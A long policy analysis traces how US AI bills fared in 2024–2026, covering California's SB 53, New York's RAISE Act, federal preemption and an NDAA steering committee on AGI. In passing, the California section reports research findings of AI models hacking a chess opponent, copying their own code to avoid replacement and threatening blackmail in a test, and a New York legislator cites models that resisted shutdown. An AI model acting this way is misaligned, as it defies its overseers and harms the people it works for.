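In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned human extinction twice in their opening summary of SB 1047 and gave no date for AGI. In July 2025, the same committee's staff opened their analysis of SB 53 by describing a model that could "help cure disease or design the next pandemic", and did not mention the 2023 extinction statement until well into the background discussion.

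They also wrote that companies were racing to create AGI and that "the finish line may not be far away", a claim about timing that had no equivalent in 2024. They supported it with the test results of OpenAI's o3 model and with Sam Altman's phrase "a few thousand days", which he had used about superintelligence, not AGI. They added that Dario Amodei thought AGI might come sooner, cited *AI 2027* in a footnote, and acknowledged that some experts doubted AGI was near or even possible.

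This is the clearest statement of the imminent-AGI argument in the official record of either California bill. But it takes up one paragraph on the eleventh page of the 29-page September analysis, and staff did not use it to justify any duty or deadline. They proposed that audits start in 2030, which anyone who believed the forecast in *AI 2027* would have considered too late.

The paragraph is the same, word for word, in the July and September analyses. Between the two, legislators removed the bill's audit requirement and cut its maximum fine by 90%. They might have cut more without the warning about AGI, but there is no sign that the warning kept any particular clause in the bill.

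Staff gave much more space to what existing models had done in experiments. A model losing at chess had tried to hack its opponent. Another, told that a newer version would replace it, had copied its own code onto the new version's computer. Anthropic's Claude 4 had threatened to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario. Staff conceded that all this had happened in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger. But most of these results were new since SB 1047, and they supplied some of the evidence for regulation that Newsom had said was missing.

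The bill's advocates avoided dates too. In July, Wiener quoted the expert report on severe harms. His September statement for the committee mostly listed the bill's provisions and promised that "safety does not stifle success". When Senate staff wrote that debates about AI safety "often center on timing", they meant how long to wait for evidence before regulating, not when AGI would arrive.

### Why Newsom signed

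In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave two main reasons for signing the bill: the expert report had provided "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", and the country had no national AI safety standards. He did not mention AGI, extinction or any forecast.

The lack of federal standards was a better reason for a state law in 2025 than it would have been a year earlier, when Biden's reporting order was still in force. Newsom also welcomed a provision that lets companies meet California's incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones, if Congress or a federal agency adopts them.

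The Senate's vote against the moratorium mattered less to Newsom's decision. It left California free to enforce a new law, but the state had been just as free in 2024, when he used his veto. The threat also remained, since a moratorium was "back in play" in Congress by the time SB 53 reached his desk, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

The expert report is a more plausible explanation for Newsom's decision to sign. He had commissioned it from respected scientists, so it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill that followed much of their advice. The report also brought Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, into the group that praised SB 53.

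But the report did not resolve Newsom's other objections to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. Both objections also apply to SB 53, and its revenue threshold strengthens the first. Newsom signed it anyway, so either these objections had never been decisive or he was willing to overlook them in a law that cost companies much less.

The sponsors of SB 53 and their allies called its demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted. The letter that the Assembly committee printed included the remark that advances in powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", but no forecast like the one Anthropic had given Newsom in 2024.

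The cuts to the bill between July and September are the best evidence that the burden on companies mattered most. By mid-July the experts had reported, the Senate had removed the moratorium, and Assembly staff had written that AGI might be near. None of that changed over the next seven weeks, yet legislators kept reducing the bill's requirements. Newsom's office apparently helped shape these changes, since Wiener thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", which by his account it had not done with SB 1047. A concern about cost also fits what Newsom had said about competitiveness before he vetoed that bill.

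This supports the burden explanation fairly well but does not rule out the others. Newsom might have signed the July version, audits included. He might also have vetoed the September version without an expert report behind it, meaning he needed both the report and the lighter duties. A private belief that AGI was near could have made him more willing to sign something, though nothing he published suggests he held one. Separating these possibilities would have required a bill with SB 1047's duties and the experts' backing, but he never received one. The nearest equivalent was in New York, where the governor used SB 53 as the model for weakening a stricter bill.

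## New York's RAISE Act: passed strong, signed weaker

In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, bargaining over individual clauses. Newsom could only sign or veto the frontier AI bills that California's legislature sent him, so Hochul's decision shows in more detail than either of his what a governor would accept.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, and both houses passed it on June 12, 2025. Hochul proposed a replacement on December 9, according to The American Prospect, and signed a compromise on December 19.

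### How a New York governor rewrites a bill

New York's legislature traditionally holds a bill until the governor asks for it, so a governor can put off a hard decision until the end of the year. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains that the governor can then negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders. She signs the bill that passed, and in return they pass a second bill that changes it. No law requires the legislature to keep the agreement, but no legislature has dared to break one. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any earlier governor, on about one in seven of the bills she receives.

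Governor Hochul's leverage comes from the veto. In June 2023 the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements, and in late December she had the bill sent to her and vetoed it. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) shows that RAISE reached her on December 9, 2025. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide.

Legislators know this when they vote, so a member who doubts a strict clause can support the bill in June and expect the governor to remove the clause in December. A big majority in New York may therefore be weaker evidence of support for a bill's exact text than the same majority in California.

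### Three versions of the law

The bill lost two of its four main requirements before it passed. MultiState reported that amendments removed the outside audit and the protection for employees who flag risks, though Bores's office thought existing labor law provided most or all of that protection.

City & State (2025) reported that Hochul's counter-offer replaced the whole bill with language taken nearly verbatim from California's SB 53. The two sides seemed stuck for a while, because Hochul treated the draft as her best offer and the sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's. The final agreement kept SB 53 as its base and added to it.

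In the table below, the passed text comes from *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The other columns rely mainly on City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The counter-offer's revenue threshold, fines and oversight are inferred from its similarity to SB 53.

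| | Passed, June 12 | Counter-offer, December 9 | Agreement, December 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban; a warning in the safety plan |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred | Within 15 days, for definite incidents only | Within 72 hours, again including reasonable belief |
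| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue | Attorney general can sue; a new state office writes rules |

The release ban was the bill's strictest clause. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. Bores told WSKG (2025) that he wanted to avoid a repeat of the tobacco companies' conduct, a comparison that California's expert report had also made. He said in an interview carried by Newsio (2025) that opponents had pushed back fiercely on this part of the bill.

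The ban was broader than Bores described. He said it applied to models that a company's own tests had found too dangerous, but a developer with reassuring test results could still have broken the law if the attorney general persuaded a court that the risk was "unreasonable", which the bill did not define. SB 1047 had contained a similar duty, so neither governor accepted a law with this clause.

The fines fell by 90 percent, the same cut that California's legislators had made to the maximum fine in SB 53.

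The change from a computing-cost test to a revenue test matters most for companies that have raised a lot of money but sold very little. A start-up that spent $1 billion on training would have had to follow the bill as passed, but under the agreement it can avoid the main duties until its revenue reaches the threshold. City & State noted that the original test would also have covered Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenues.

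The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline. They also got changes to the requirements for safety plans, which must now describe in "detail" how a company will "handle" risks. Hochul's draft had asked how it would "approach" them.

In one respect the agreement is stricter than the bill the legislature passed. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, charge developers fees to fund its work and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). California's legislators had removed a comparable regulator from SB 1047 after Anthropic objected to it. New York's office could later tighten the rules without a new statute, although its powers are narrower than the sponsors had hoped.

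### Why legislators voted for it

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, with Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat, opposed. New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript, lists only the senators who voted no. Later that day, 59 senators also voted on a labor bill, splitting 38 to 21 with only Republicans opposed. If the same senators took part in both votes, 37 Democrats and 21 Republicans supported RAISE.

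The Senate's margin is less impressive than it looks. Senators took up RAISE during a long run of minor bills on the last day of the session. Just before it, they voted 58 to 1 to let a county assessor consider a late application for a property tax exemption, and just after it, they passed another property tax bill 59 to 0. Gounardes was the only senator who spoke about RAISE.

Even so, Republicans were willing to oppose rules for business that day. On the labor bill, which limited employers' power to recover training costs from departing workers, George Borrello questioned the sponsor at length and complained about the effect on companies that hire lifeguards and truck drivers. Yet BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists him and another Republican, Tony Palumbo, as sponsors of RAISE. A likely explanation is that RAISE would have imposed duties on only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Google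 and Meta, and none on the employers Borrello was worried about.

The Assembly spent about 90 minutes on the bill. Bores later wrote that a majority of Republicans and nearly every Democrat in the legislature had supported it. Since Senate Republicans supported it almost unanimously, most of the Republican opposition must have been in the Assembly.

Several Assembly members doubted that there was much to fear. Lester Chang could imagine AI in marketing and fashion, but said, "I don't see deaths." Daniel Norber brought up *Terminator 2* and did not want the bill to scare anybody. Another member asked whether a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers would fall below the bill's threshold of 100. Bores replied that existing law dealt with liability after the fact, and that the bill would make developers plan for the most extreme cases. When a member asked what problem he was trying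 to prevent, he named bioterrorism and mentioned models that had resisted being shut down. He also pointed out that an opponent's memo had estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee.

The bill's low cost and the small number of companies it affected are enough to explain most of the votes. Its stated purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk, and that argument probably persuaded some members, but nobody gave them a date for AGI during the debate.

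### Why the sponsors said the state could not wait

In his floor speech, Gounardes said that AI companies were building something "far beyond our ability to fully understand". He cited an article against the federal moratorium that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published in the *New York Times* the week before, to show that even a developer wanted government to require safety plans. The article also contained Amodei's two-year forecast, but Gounardes left the forecast out.

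He also said that AI was "right now" fully capable of being used to create chemical and biological weapons. That was stronger than the evidence in his own press release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, which quoted OpenAI as saying that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. The release also quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert-led review, on the possibility of "near-future" systems leading to society losing control of AI. "Near-future" is a vague claim about timing, and it also covered hacking, biological attacks and effects on jobs.

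Bores came closer to the imminent-AGI argument in an article for Transformer that autumn, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He began by saying that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had made clear they were in a race for "transformative AI" in which every second counted. But he used their belief to explain why companies cut corners. If one company tests a model for six months and a rival releases after three, the first loses customers and tests for three months the next time. This reasoning holds even if the companies are wrong about how close they are, as long as they act on that belief.

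Bores cited present-day evidence of danger. He pointed to research in which MIT students without scientific training used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses that could cause a pandemic. He also said that AI was already shortening the time needed to develop cyberattacks. In November he added Anthropic's disclosure that China had used its model in a cyberattack, and he was shocked that the company had not been required to report it.

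When Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors warned in a press release that "the policy window to address severe risks may close soon", and Bores spoke of a "narrow window". This language could reflect an expectation that AGI would arrive within two years or that Congress would override the states.

The starting date suggests that nobody in the negotiation treated forecasts that AGI was near as binding. The passed bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Andrews reported that under the agreement, the law starts on January 1, 2027. Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, so the main duties would begin at about the time Anthropic expected the technology to arrive. The sponsors publicized several concessions they had won from Hochul, but an earlier start was not among them.

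### What Hochul objected to

In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She said the agreement added standardized criteria for the safety frameworks that developers must publish.

The objection applies to the release ban, which depended on an undefined level of risk, but it does not explain her other changes. A fine of $1 million is no more specific than one of $10 million, and a company knows its spending on computing about as precisely as its revenue. These other changes all made the law cheaper for companies and closer to California's.

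On signing the RAISE Act, Hochul said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. In September, the sponsors had cited SB 53 as proof that safeguards were possible (New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). That argument helped them answer critics who thought a frontier AI law was impractical, but it also pointed Hochul to a milder law that answered the same objection. An anonymous source complained to Transformer that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling (Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*).

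Supporters of the original bill also appealed to child safety, an argument that had worked against the federal moratorium. In a December 12 letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, New York parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media. But the bill covered disasters with at least 100 victims or $1 billion in damage, so it offered these parents little direct protection, and their appeal did not save the release ban.

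None of Hochul's public explanations quoted here mentions AGI or forecasts of AI progress. Her draft is also hard to read as a judgment about AI's future, because she took almost all of it from another state.

### Lobbyists, fundraisers and a $100 million super PAC

The sponsors said technology lobbyists and investors had spent "millions" to kill or weaken the bill. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an investigation by Transformer, found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025.

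The American Prospect reported that two of the bill's opponents had also recently held fundraisers for Hochul. They were Ron Conway, the investor who had supported Newsom in the 2021 recall, and Tech:NYC, an industry association. Conway had opposed the bill for months. Tech:NYC wanted it to be more like California's law. Hochul then proposed that change, and Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her after the signing. But supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her too. The match between Tech:NYC's request and Hochul's proposal is good evidence that industry influenced the text, though its arguments may have influenced her as much as its fundraising.

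Leading the Future had the largest sum. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. WSKG reported that its backers had pledged $100 million. The Tech Oversight Project says that the backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and that the super PAC copied the cryptocurrency industry's practice of paying for attack ads against unfriendly candidates.

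In November 2025 Leading the Future named its first target, Bores, who was running for the congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. The group used the race argument against him, calling RAISE an example of state laws that would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". In December it released an advertisement claiming that the act would create a "chaotic patchwork".

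The campaign cannot have affected the votes in June, and it did not make Bores abandon the bill. Its most plausible influence was on other politicians, including Hochul, who would face voters herself in 2026 and could see how sponsoring a strict AI law might hurt a politician. We don't know whether she considered this. The group's stated complaint was about a patchwork of state laws, and modeling the text on SB 53 resolved much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law because two large states would now have similar rules.

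### Did Trump's order change the outcome?

On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order could have made her more cautious, because New York risked a lawsuit, or more determined to sign, because signing would let her defy an unpopular president in a Democratic state.

The dates make the first possibility less likely. Hochul sent her counter-offer two days before the order. She may have expected it, since Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described Trump as already pushing ahead with his plans, and a law that matched California's would be harder to attack as part of a patchwork. But the text became stricter after the order. The 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the new office were added to the deal between December 9 and December 19.

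The second possibility has more support. Berman and Oberfield called the signing "an ostensible act of defiance", and Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI. I do." But her counter-offer shows that she was prepared to sign some version of the bill before the order. The order probably made a veto more embarrassing, which would have given the sponsors more leverage in the last week of bargaining, though not enough to restore the release ban.

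## Congress at the end of 2025: preemption again, and a clause on AGI

President Trump issued his executive order during the bargaining over RAISE, after Congress had again failed to override state AI laws. Supporters of preemption spent November 2025 trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, and gave up in early December. The bill became law on December 18 without preemption, but with a clause directing the Pentagon to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

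Members of Congress attach many kinds of measures to the defense bill because it passes every year. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has taken this route, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). But the bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text in private, so they tend to drop anything that might lose votes. A provision's survival mainly shows that nobody powerful objected strongly to it.

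### The second attempt at preemption

Trump wanted "one Federal Standard" for AI instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). He urged Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately, and warned that a patchwork of state rules would undermine American competitiveness (Fisher Phillips, *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*). His AI adviser, David Sacks, led the late push in Congress. A draft executive order against state AI laws had already leaked, and Republican leaders reportedly asked Trump to hold it back while they negotiated, according to a news story on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

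On December 2, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). He did not say who had blocked it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) described fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors.

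Democrats had more power over this bill than over the budget bill in July. Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to reach 60, so a united Democratic caucus could have stopped preemption if it had been willing to delay the defense bill. This made the Republican opponents less clearly pivotal than the four senators who had threatened the moratorium that summer. Republican opposition probably still mattered, because party leaders had less reason to fight Democrats over a provision that divided their own party.

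Republicans who opposed preemption gave nearly the same reasons as before. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas stressed the states' role in protecting consumers while there were no federal rules, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Josh Hawley called the provision "terrible" and suggested that industry lobbying had brought the idea back. More than 200 state legislators objected that preemption would limit their work on AI's effects, and Marjorie Taylor Greene said that "Federalism must be preserved", as The Washington Stand reported.

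None of these statements mentions AGI. In June, Greene had cited states' rights and also argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. In her November statement she reached the same conclusion from states' rights alone, so the argument about AI's future was probably not essential to her position.

Advocates of AI safety again worked within a much broader coalition. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, an account from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie credits parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. That organization was part of the campaign, but its description fits the public record, in which the most prominent objections came from people defending state power or consumers.

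### The executive order and its exception for children

Trump signed the order on December 11. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. In it, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, much as Ted Cruz had tried to do in the summer. Finally, he told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override any state AI laws conflicting with his policy.

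The draft law was not to override state protections for children. This exception did not apply to the lawsuits, but it addressed one of the main objections that had defeated the moratorium. The order made no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53. The White House apparently saw more need to reassure people worried about children than people worried about loss of control, which gives some support to Shakeel Hashim's guess that a moratorium limited to laws on catastrophic risk could have passed in July.

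Congress has still not enacted preemption. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) would override state laws on AI development for three years, and in late November 2026 the industry was still lobbying for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### A Pentagon committee on AGI

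The clause on AGI began as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on July 31, 2025. Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had co-hosted Schumer's AI forums. AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense* (2025) lists one cosponsor, a Democrat. The bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior defense officials. A version of it became section 1535 of the defense act, whose text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

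| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Human control | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Guardrails to keep appropriate human decision-making, and a study of people's ability to override AI |
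| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Report to Congress | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |
| End of the committee | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |

Four of the committee's six duties mention AGI. The committee must develop a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and for reducing their risks. It must also forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and propose defenses against their use of it. The other two duties concern the effects of advanced AI on military commanders and a strategy for adopting it.

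The negotiators took AGI out of the committee's name and dropped its definition, but they added more about human control. The Pentagon can therefore decide for itself what counts as AGI. Its decision makes little difference, since the committee has to plan for any AI more advanced than existing AI.

The section places no requirements on AI companies, such as testing models, reporting incidents or giving the committee information. Section 1513 of the same act will affect companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. It orders security standards against theft, tampering and similar threats, and defense contracts will require companies to meet those standards. They protect the military as a customer, and a company could avoid them by not selling to it.

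### Did forecasts of AGI produce the clause?

The text matches the imminent-AGI argument more closely than anything in the European, Californian or New York laws, because it names AGI and sets early deadlines. The committee's report is due at about the time Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive. Rounds introduced his bill five weeks after Anthropic's Jack Clark gave that forecast to a House committee.

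But the deadlines are weak evidence, because Congress often gives a new panel about a year to report, and section 1535 calls for forecasts "across multiple time horizons". Rounds's bill contains no findings explaining why he wanted the committee and gives no date for AGI. His interest also predates the forecasts of 2025, since the 2024 roadmap he published with Schumer had already called for congressional committees to study AGI. A senator could want AGI studied because he thought it was two years away, or because he had heard very different estimates and did not know which to believe.

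Concern about China explains the clause's appeal at least as well. A member of Congress who doubted that AGI was near could still want to know what China was doing about it. Two of the committee's six duties are about adversaries. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans for the committee and suggested topics related to competition with China, according to *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026).

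Safety groups welcomed the clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* includes it on the grounds that preparing for future risks requires planning now. The vote on the defense act doesn't show how many members of Congress agreed, because the act is 1,259 pages long and few members would have voted against all of it over one committee.

The argument that AGI might be coming therefore seems to have mattered when Rounds wrote his bill, and it clearly shaped the text, but there is no sign that it had to change anyone's vote.

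### How much the committee can do

Basumallik and colleagues doubted that the committee would accomplish much unless its leaders took a personal interest. The committee has no staff or budget of its own. If the Pentagon set it up by the April 1, 2026, deadline and it met only as often as the law requires, it would meet three or four times before its report was due. Its members, who include the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, already have full-time jobs and might delegate the work to people with less authority. As of June 30, 2026, no public record showed whether the committee existed.

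The Pentagon's leaders also had different priorities from those in the clause. Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is the race argument applied to the military's own use of AI. The committee could share that view and still comply with the law, because Congress told it to write a strategy for adopting advanced AI as well as one for overseeing it.

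### The GAIN AI Act and two versions of the race argument

The GAIN AI Act would have required a few very large companies that make advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia, to offer the chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it as an amendment to the defense bill (*SA 3714*, Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate included it in its version of the bill, but the House did not, and the negotiators left it out of the final version.

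Supporters and opponents both said they wanted to beat China. Supporters argued that giving American buyers first access to chips would preserve the country's lead in AI (Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, 2025). They included Microsoft, a large buyer of these chips, and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nvidia replied that the rule would make American companies less competitive and that there was no evidence of American customers being unable to get chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*). The Trump administration feared that the act would undermine its plan to sell American technology widely around the world and would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025).

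A forecast of AGI could have helped to settle this disagreement. If AGI will arrive in 2027, who has the best chips in 2026 matters much more than losing Chinese customers for a year or two. If the competition will last for decades, a seller might worry more that export limits would push Chinese companies to build a rival chip industry. Clark had linked AGI forecasts to chip exports in June, when he argued for tighter controls. But in these accounts, the act's supporters argue about access and competitiveness and give no date for AGI.

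The negotiators most likely dropped the act because the White House and Nvidia opposed it. Sacks had been urging Republican senators to remove it since September. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credits the company's lobbying. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and members of Congress on December 3, but those meetings were probably too late to have caused the decision, which was reported that same day.

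Congress restricted other business with China in the same bill. The defense act limits American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and other sensitive technologies, with $150 million a year for two years to enforce the limits. It also bans the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon. The race argument could therefore help pass binding rules when the White House and the country's most valuable chipmaker did not oppose them. The fight over chips continued after the negotiators' decision. In July 2026, Senate leaders included three export bills in their package of changes to the next defense bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

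### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had worked together on licensing in 2023, made the boldest federal proposal of these months. They introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, the day Gavin Newsom signed SB 53.

Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for at least seven years. It would look for dangers such as loss of control, autonomous behavior and signs that a system was approaching superintelligence, and would advise Congress on how to respond. Developers who broke the bill's rules would pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, whereas SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation.

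The bill's opening section describes AI as advancing toward human-level ability but doesn't forecast when it will get there. The section also lists risks to jobs, civil liberties and economic competitiveness, which Hawley had been raising since 2023. He could have written much of the bill without believing that AGI was near, although the provisions on superintelligence would be strange if he thought superintelligence was impossible or centuries away.

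Blumenthal's record suggests that his support did not depend on a particular date. In July 2023 he thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and it still had not arrived when he cosponsored a bill to prepare for it. He may have moved his forecast back, or he may have thought all along that the possibility was enough to justify preparing.

LegisLetter lists cosponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee, one of whom sits on the Commerce Committee. The Tennessean is almost certainly Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee. If so, she supported federal testing for loss of control months after she had been willing to accept a five-year pause that covered state laws on the same subject. She may have become more worried about advanced AI. But she had always wanted Congress to write its own rules, and she could get that from the bill without taking any view on AGI.

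The bill went to the Commerce Committee and is still there. Cruz, the committee's chairman, favors lighter rules. In September 2026, Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). No AI safety bill had enough support at that point to reach the floor.

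### Dates at the hearings

Witnesses at the 2025 hearings, including Clark, Helen Toner and Tarun Chhabra, gave the firmest dates for AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the China committee's senior Democrat, warned of a "rogue AI army" at the June hearing where Clark testified. He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and the law. His warning was about what AGI might do, and his proposed rule would make sense whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2047. The warning is evidence that a senior member was concerned about AGI, but it is little evidence of whether he had accepted Clark's date.

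The hearing was about competition with China, which made it easy for members to discuss AGI without agreeing on how to regulate it. Clark's requests had mixed results. By the end of the year, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for adopting advanced AI, but the chip controls in the GAIN AI Act had failed and the testing bill had not left committee.

### Studying AGI and regulating it

Only one of these measures that mention AGI became law, and it requires officials to hold meetings and write a report. The Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required testing and imposed daily fines, did not get a committee vote. This is what we would expect if claims about AGI led Congress to study AI more readily than to regulate it.

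A simpler explanation for the pattern, though, is that a committee of officials places no burden on companies, so they have no reason to oppose it, and Congress readily creates such groups for many purposes. The same defense act set up a task force on secure environments where staff can experiment with AI and a team to write standards for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Neither needed a forecast of AGI to pass. Talk of AGI may have determined what the steering committee would study without making Congress more willing to order studies.

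The steering committee proposal succeeded partly because it was in a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. The bills to establish the AI Safety Institute in law were equally undemanding, but they never got a floor vote in 2024. Rounds's proposal probably wouldn't have got one either if it had remained a separate bill with one cosponsor.

The strongest reason to think the AGI argument had an effect is that people who disagree about timing can still agree to prepare. A senator who expects AGI in 2027 and one who only wants to know whether China is close to it can both vote for a committee. They are much less likely to agree on a rule that delays an American company's next model, because the second senator would see the delay as a certain harm with only a possible benefit.

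Congress also wrote the defense act's other AI plans on the assumption that there is time. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to set standards for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems it already uses. Anyone in Congress who was confident that AGI would arrive in early 2027 would have had good reason to ask for earlier deadlines.

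## What happened to AI bills that did not rest on AGI

Frontier AI bills were a small part of what state legislators proposed on AI. By May 2025, legislators in 45 states and Puerto Rico had filed at least 550 AI bills that year, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by CT Mirror (2025). The count includes bills on every AI subject, from discrimination to deepfakes, and does not show how many passed.

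California offers a rough baseline for vetoes. Newsom vetoed 183 bills in 2024, or 18 percent of those that reached him, according to CalMatters figures in KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. He had vetoed 15 percent the year before. A veto of an AI bill is therefore fairly ordinary, and the reason may have little to do with AI.

For a closer comparison, the table lists eight bills that resemble the frontier AI bills but whose supporters argued from present-day problems. They are among the better-known bills of this kind, and several went to governors who also decided on frontier AI bills. New York's health privacy bill was not specifically about AI, but Hochul vetoed it on the day she signed the RAISE Act.

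The Colorado votes come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the Virginia votes from the Virginia Public Access Project's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025). The 2024 Connecticut vote comes from CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), and the 2025 Connecticut vote from CT Mirror.

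| Bill | Aim | Votes | Executive action | Main opponents or critics | Executive's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Prevent discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions | House 41–22; Senate 28–7 | Polis signed it in May 2024 and a delay in August 2025 | Business and technology groups | Wanted a national conversation, but feared harm to innovation |
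| Virginia HB 2094 | Much the same | House 52–46; Senate 21–19 | Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 | Business groups; privacy advocates who found it too weak | Burden on start-ups |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Much the same in 2024; mostly disclosure in 2025 | Senate 24–12, then 32–4; no House vote | Lamont threatened a veto both years | Lamont; Senate Republicans in 2024 | One state should not act alone |
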